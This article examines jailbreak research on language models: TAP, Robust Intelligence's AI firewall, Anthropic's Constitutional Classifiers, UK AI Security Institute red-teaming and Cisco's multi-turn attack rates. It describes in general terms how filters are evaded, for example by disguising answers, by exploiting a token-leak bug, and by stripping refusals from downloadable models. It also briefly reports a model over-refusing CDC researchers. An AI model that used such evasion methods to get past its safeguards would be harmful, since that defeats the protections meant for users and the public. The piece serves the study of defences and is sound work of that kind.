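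They also recognised that their work could help people obtain harmful material more easily. They published the full method and code because they thought this was important for open research on the models' weaknesses, and they hoped developers would train their models on the jailbreaks it finds. OpenAI had hired experts in many fields to search GPT-4 for weaknesses by hand, and an automatic search could do some of that work for much less money.

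One defence of publishing TAP is that PAIR was already public and could break GPT-4 on 60% of the same requests, so TAP gave attackers a more efficient version of something they already had. This is a better defence than the usual one, that publishing an attack pushes the maker to release a fix. That hardly applied here, because Robust Intelligence itself saw no "obvious patches" that would fix the underlying weakness and offered its AI Firewall instead.

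## Singer's remedy and the evidence since

No patch for jailbreaks is in sight, so a company that wants to use a language model has to decide how to manage the risk. Singer gave his advice in August 2023, between the Nvidia tests and TAP, in *How To Make AI Safer & More Reliable* (2023), an episode of the podcast *What's Your Problem*.

### Test, narrow the task, then filter

Jacob Goldstein, the host, pointed out that nobody can find every weakness one at a time, and asked how Singer's AI firewall dealt with that. Singer listed the firewall third, after two other measures. He said a company should first run "exhaustive validation and testing" on a model before using it, then work out what it wants the model to do and restrict the model to that minimal task.

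Narrowing the task is probably the cheapest of these measures, and companies don't have to buy it from a security firm. But the Nvidia tests show that the method matters. The jobs bot was assigned a narrow task and still discussed the Franco-Prussian War. A limit on which records a bot can access, like Nvidia's trust boundary, applies however the bot behaves.

Singer was modest about the firewall. His company's stated mission was to eliminate AI risk, not just reduce it, but he said he expected to be striving for that forever. In the meantime he wanted to "manage expectations". The firewall could check in real time for the problems his company already knew how to test for, so a new kind of attack might get through.

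He also expected the risk to grow. He said risk depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage it does. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, so unusual inputs were bound to turn up. Companies were also starting to let models write code, query databases and place orders, so a small error could do more harm. He said his company was still working out how to test models at that scale and how to protect chains of models that act on each other's output.

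Singer credited "algorithmic" testing methods with the leak in the Nvidia tests, but his company's posts describe researchers trying requests by hand. Automated testing was one of the company's products.

In May 2025 Singer discussed AI security with Mikhail Belkin, a professor at the University of California, San Diego. The programme notes for UCSD-TV's *Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2025) describe the firewall as a tool for detecting and fixing the mistakes that even sophisticated AI will make.

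### Why he expects no complete fix

In 2025, Harvard Magazine asked Singer whether AI's vulnerabilities can ever be fully resolved. He said no, because attackers adapt as the technology changes and organisations make mistakes, such as forgetting to update software or setting up a cloud service wrongly. He said that computer science can offer "provable guarantees" in some areas, such as quantum cryptography, but these guarantees don't prevent such mistakes.

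The point about attackers is incomplete. People have been attacking ordinary encryption for decades too, and the best methods have held up well. But cryptographers can define exactly what an attacker must not be able to do. Nobody has an exact definition of a harmful request, so researchers can't prove anything comparable about a chatbot.

Protection helps even without a complete fix, just as a lock that an expert can pick in an hour still keeps most burglars out. Singer concluded that society accepts trade-offs and will do so with AI: "Some of that risk we will accept, and we'll protect against whatever we can." This position is sensible but also convenient for someone selling protection, because no single failure can count against it. He didn't say how to decide which risks are acceptable. Olivia Farrar, the former Robust Intelligence employee who wrote the article, describes the firewall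 as an innovation and doesn't ask how often it fails.

To judge a filter, a buyer needs to know how much harder it makes an attack and how many harmless requests it blocks.

### Does the evidence support the AI firewall?

Robust Intelligence recommended putting a filter around the model, but in its own experiment TAP got past one such filter, Meta's Llama Guard, on 84% of the requests to GPT-4.

Singer's side can fairly point out that Llama Guard was a general-purpose filter that nobody had adjusted to GPT-4's particular weaknesses. Robust Intelligence's idea was to test a model first and then fit the filter to the results. Cisco makes the same case for AI Defense, which uses automated tests to look for a model's vulnerabilities and then recommends guardrails. The filter would also be one of several layers of defense.

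Layering filters can help a great deal. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. But the misses are usually related, because filters trained on similar examples tend to miss similar attacks. An attacker who keeps rewording a request is also searching for the cases that both filters miss. A second filter therefore helps most when it checks something the first one doesn't.

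The reply is plausible, but Singer's team didn't test it in their published research. In January 2025 Singer took part in a study of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model newly famous for its low training cost. Cisco and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran an automated jailbreak attack on the model using 50 harmful requests, and it failed to block any of them. The assessment cost less than $50. Cisco wrote that the results reaffirmed the importance of "third-party guardrails", but the researchers didn't test one in the study.

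The same attack succeeded on 26% of requests to OpenAI's o1 and on 36% to 96% for the other models, according to SecurityWeek. So the results support choosing a different model at least as strongly as buying a filter. Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have made the model less safe. That is a guess, since the study compared finished models and couldn't separate the effect of the training method from that of each company's work on refusals.

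### Anthropic's fitted filters

The best evidence for Singer's reply comes from Anthropic, which builds filters for its own Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a written list of what the model may discuss, such as high-school chemistry, and what it may not, such as buying restricted chemicals. They had a language model turn the list into many examples and trained two filters on them. One filter checks the request, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off partway through. Sharma and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, because an attack that gets through a hole in one layer will usually be blocked by another.

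They then invited 405 people to break an early version, with rewards of up to $15,000. The goal was a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most of the dangerous questions in a field. The participants had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's, though some did extract harmful information.

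The early version of the filters refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version, built to block requests about chemical weapons, refused over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without filters. It raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by about 24%.

A programming mistake was behind one entry that looked at first like a universal jailbreak. The filter worked, but the software around it let the system send up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the filter had flagged a reply. This is the sort of human error Singer had in mind.

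Attackers did adapt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing of the first design found 13 serious weaknesses, including four universal jailbreaks that took an average of 27 hours to find. Some attackers got the model to disguise its answer so the filter on replies couldn't recognise it without seeing the question. Robust Intelligence's homemade filters for employee numbers had failed in a similar way.

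Anthropic's repair was a filter that reads the reply together with the request. Testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts to break it, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the old design. That is about half the rate, but with only two cases the difference could be chance. One of the two was a universal jailbreak, which took 100 hours to find.

The latest version also checks the model's internal activity, which takes little compute. Cunningham and colleagues found that this check seemed to detect different things from the ordinary filters, so the combination worked better than either alone, consistent with the argument for layers. In over 1,700 hours of testing, no tester found a jailbreak that answered all eight target questions in as much detail as an unguarded model. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged only 0.05% of conversations. But experts working outside the rewards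 programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, had found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version.

Successful jailbreaks can also make a model less useful. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks of this kind to Claude Opus 4, its score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. Someone trying to build a weapon from the answers would have to deal with the extra mistakes. The researchers find this only partly reassuring, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find one that reduces the model's accuracy less.

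These results support the general idea of a fitted, layered filter much better than they support the AI firewall. Anthropic was defending a small group of topics, while a firewall sold to businesses must handle everything from leaked records to bad medical advice. Anthropic's newest filter also needs access to the model's internals, which an outside vendor doesn't have when the model is closed. This access gave Anthropic an advantage as the developer of both the model and the filter, whereas Singer had argued in 2021 that the people who build software shouldn't also build its protection. Anthropic was also testing its own product, although it paid outsiders to break it.

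The low refusal rate is an average over all users, so it is a poor guide to how often models refuse biologists, whose everyday questions look most like dangerous ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

### How much work a jailbreak takes

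The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that has tested models from many companies and doesn't sell a filter. In 2024 it tried basic jailbreaks on four models, repeating each attack five times, and got harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*.

By the end of 2025 the evidence was more mixed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which UKTN covered in *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025), reports finding universal jailbreaks for every system the institute had tested. But it also compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the older system's protections against biological misuse in ten minutes with an already public attack, while breaking the newer system's protections took over seven hours and required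 a new attack.

This is the clearest evidence that a safeguard can be worth having even though it fails. It compares just two systems, though, and progress elsewhere has been slower. Companies have concentrated their best defences on a few subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (the people who simulate attacks), said his team needed about five hours to get answers on biological misuse from one model, but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

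The pattern continued in 2026, when Davies's team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking tips, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The team also used software to send thousands of questions to another system, which the newspaper left unnamed for safety reasons, until the model gave instructions for making a lethal mixture.

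Davies calls hours of work "a pretty rough metric". The hours are an expert's, and a beginner would need far longer to find the same attack. But once an expert has published a universal jailbreak, a beginner can copy it until the company fixes it. The delay is most valuable when the company is watching for the thousands of failed attempts that come before a successful one.

None of this prevents the misuse of models that anyone can download. The institute found that users can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and switch off any filter around it. Singer's remedy may protect the customers and data of a business that runs DeepSeek R1 behind a firewall, but a criminal can run the same model without one. To limit this wider misuse, the institute hopes only that strong safeguards on the best models will buy time before the same abilities become cheap and widely available.

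### Attacks that unfold over a conversation

Each TAP attack had to work in a single message. Singer's Cisco colleagues Conley and Chang (2026) have since also tested attacks in which the attacker can send further messages. In *Proprietary Problems*, they attacked 15 closed models from five companies, using about 2,000 single messages per model and 1,456 conversations in all. The table gives some of their success rates, as SiliconANGLE reported them in *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026).

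| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Every model failed some of the time, which supports Singer. But failure rates differed greatly between models, and could also change with a model's settings. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, cut its failure rate in conversations from 88% to 43%.

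Amazon's model, in the last row of the table, did better in conversations than against single messages. This looks odd, because a real attacker can open a conversation with whatever single message works best, so extra turns should never make the attack harder. The result suggests that the two tests used different attacks, and some of the increase for the other models may come from that difference and not from the extra turns. The rates also don't measure danger, because hate speech, profanity and specialised advice were prominent among the single-message failures.

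Conley and Chang conclude that "the security perimeter has to move outside the model", for example to guardrails and monitoring. They tested models without a company's own instructions or filters, so their results show that the models need added protection but don't measure how much a filter provides. SiliconANGLE notes that the findings feed into Cisco's AI Defense.

In July 2026 Constantin reported that Cisco researchers had also got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns and obtained information about biological weapons. The 88% in the headline probably isn't the success rate for biological weapons, because it matches the highest figure in the May report, which was for one version of Grok and covered many kinds of harmful requests.

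### Singer's 2023 claims in hindsight

Later evidence has supported his description of jailbreaks as a "systematic safety issue". The UK institute broke every system it tested, which is better evidence than TAP provided because the testers were independent of Singer and faced much stronger defences.

Singer claimed to have a systematic way of attacking any language model. This was not true of TAP, but it looks less far-fetched as a prediction because the UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

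Singer's complaint in December 2023 that nobody was looking at the problem was already wrong, and it has held up the least well of his claims. The UK AI Security Institute had begun testing models the month before. It says it has since found dozens of weaknesses in biological safeguards through joint testing with OpenAI and Anthropic. The attention has made some attacks much harder but has not produced a complete fix.

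His company's claim that more capable models are easier to break hasn't held up either. The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack and found almost no relationship, with capability accounting for about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies saw a slight tendency for more capable models to resist better. The institute attributes most of the difference to how much effort a company puts into its defences. This is a more hopeful finding than Robust Intelligence's, because companies can choose to put in more effort.

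Goldstein asked Singer what problem he would be working on in five years if everything went well, and Singer answered, "exactly the same problem". Three years into that five-year forecast, Cisco is still adding to its tools for finding weaknesses. In November 2026, Chang and Varakantam (2026) announced in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* that the company would use one of Anthropic's most powerful models to attack its customers' AI systems before release.
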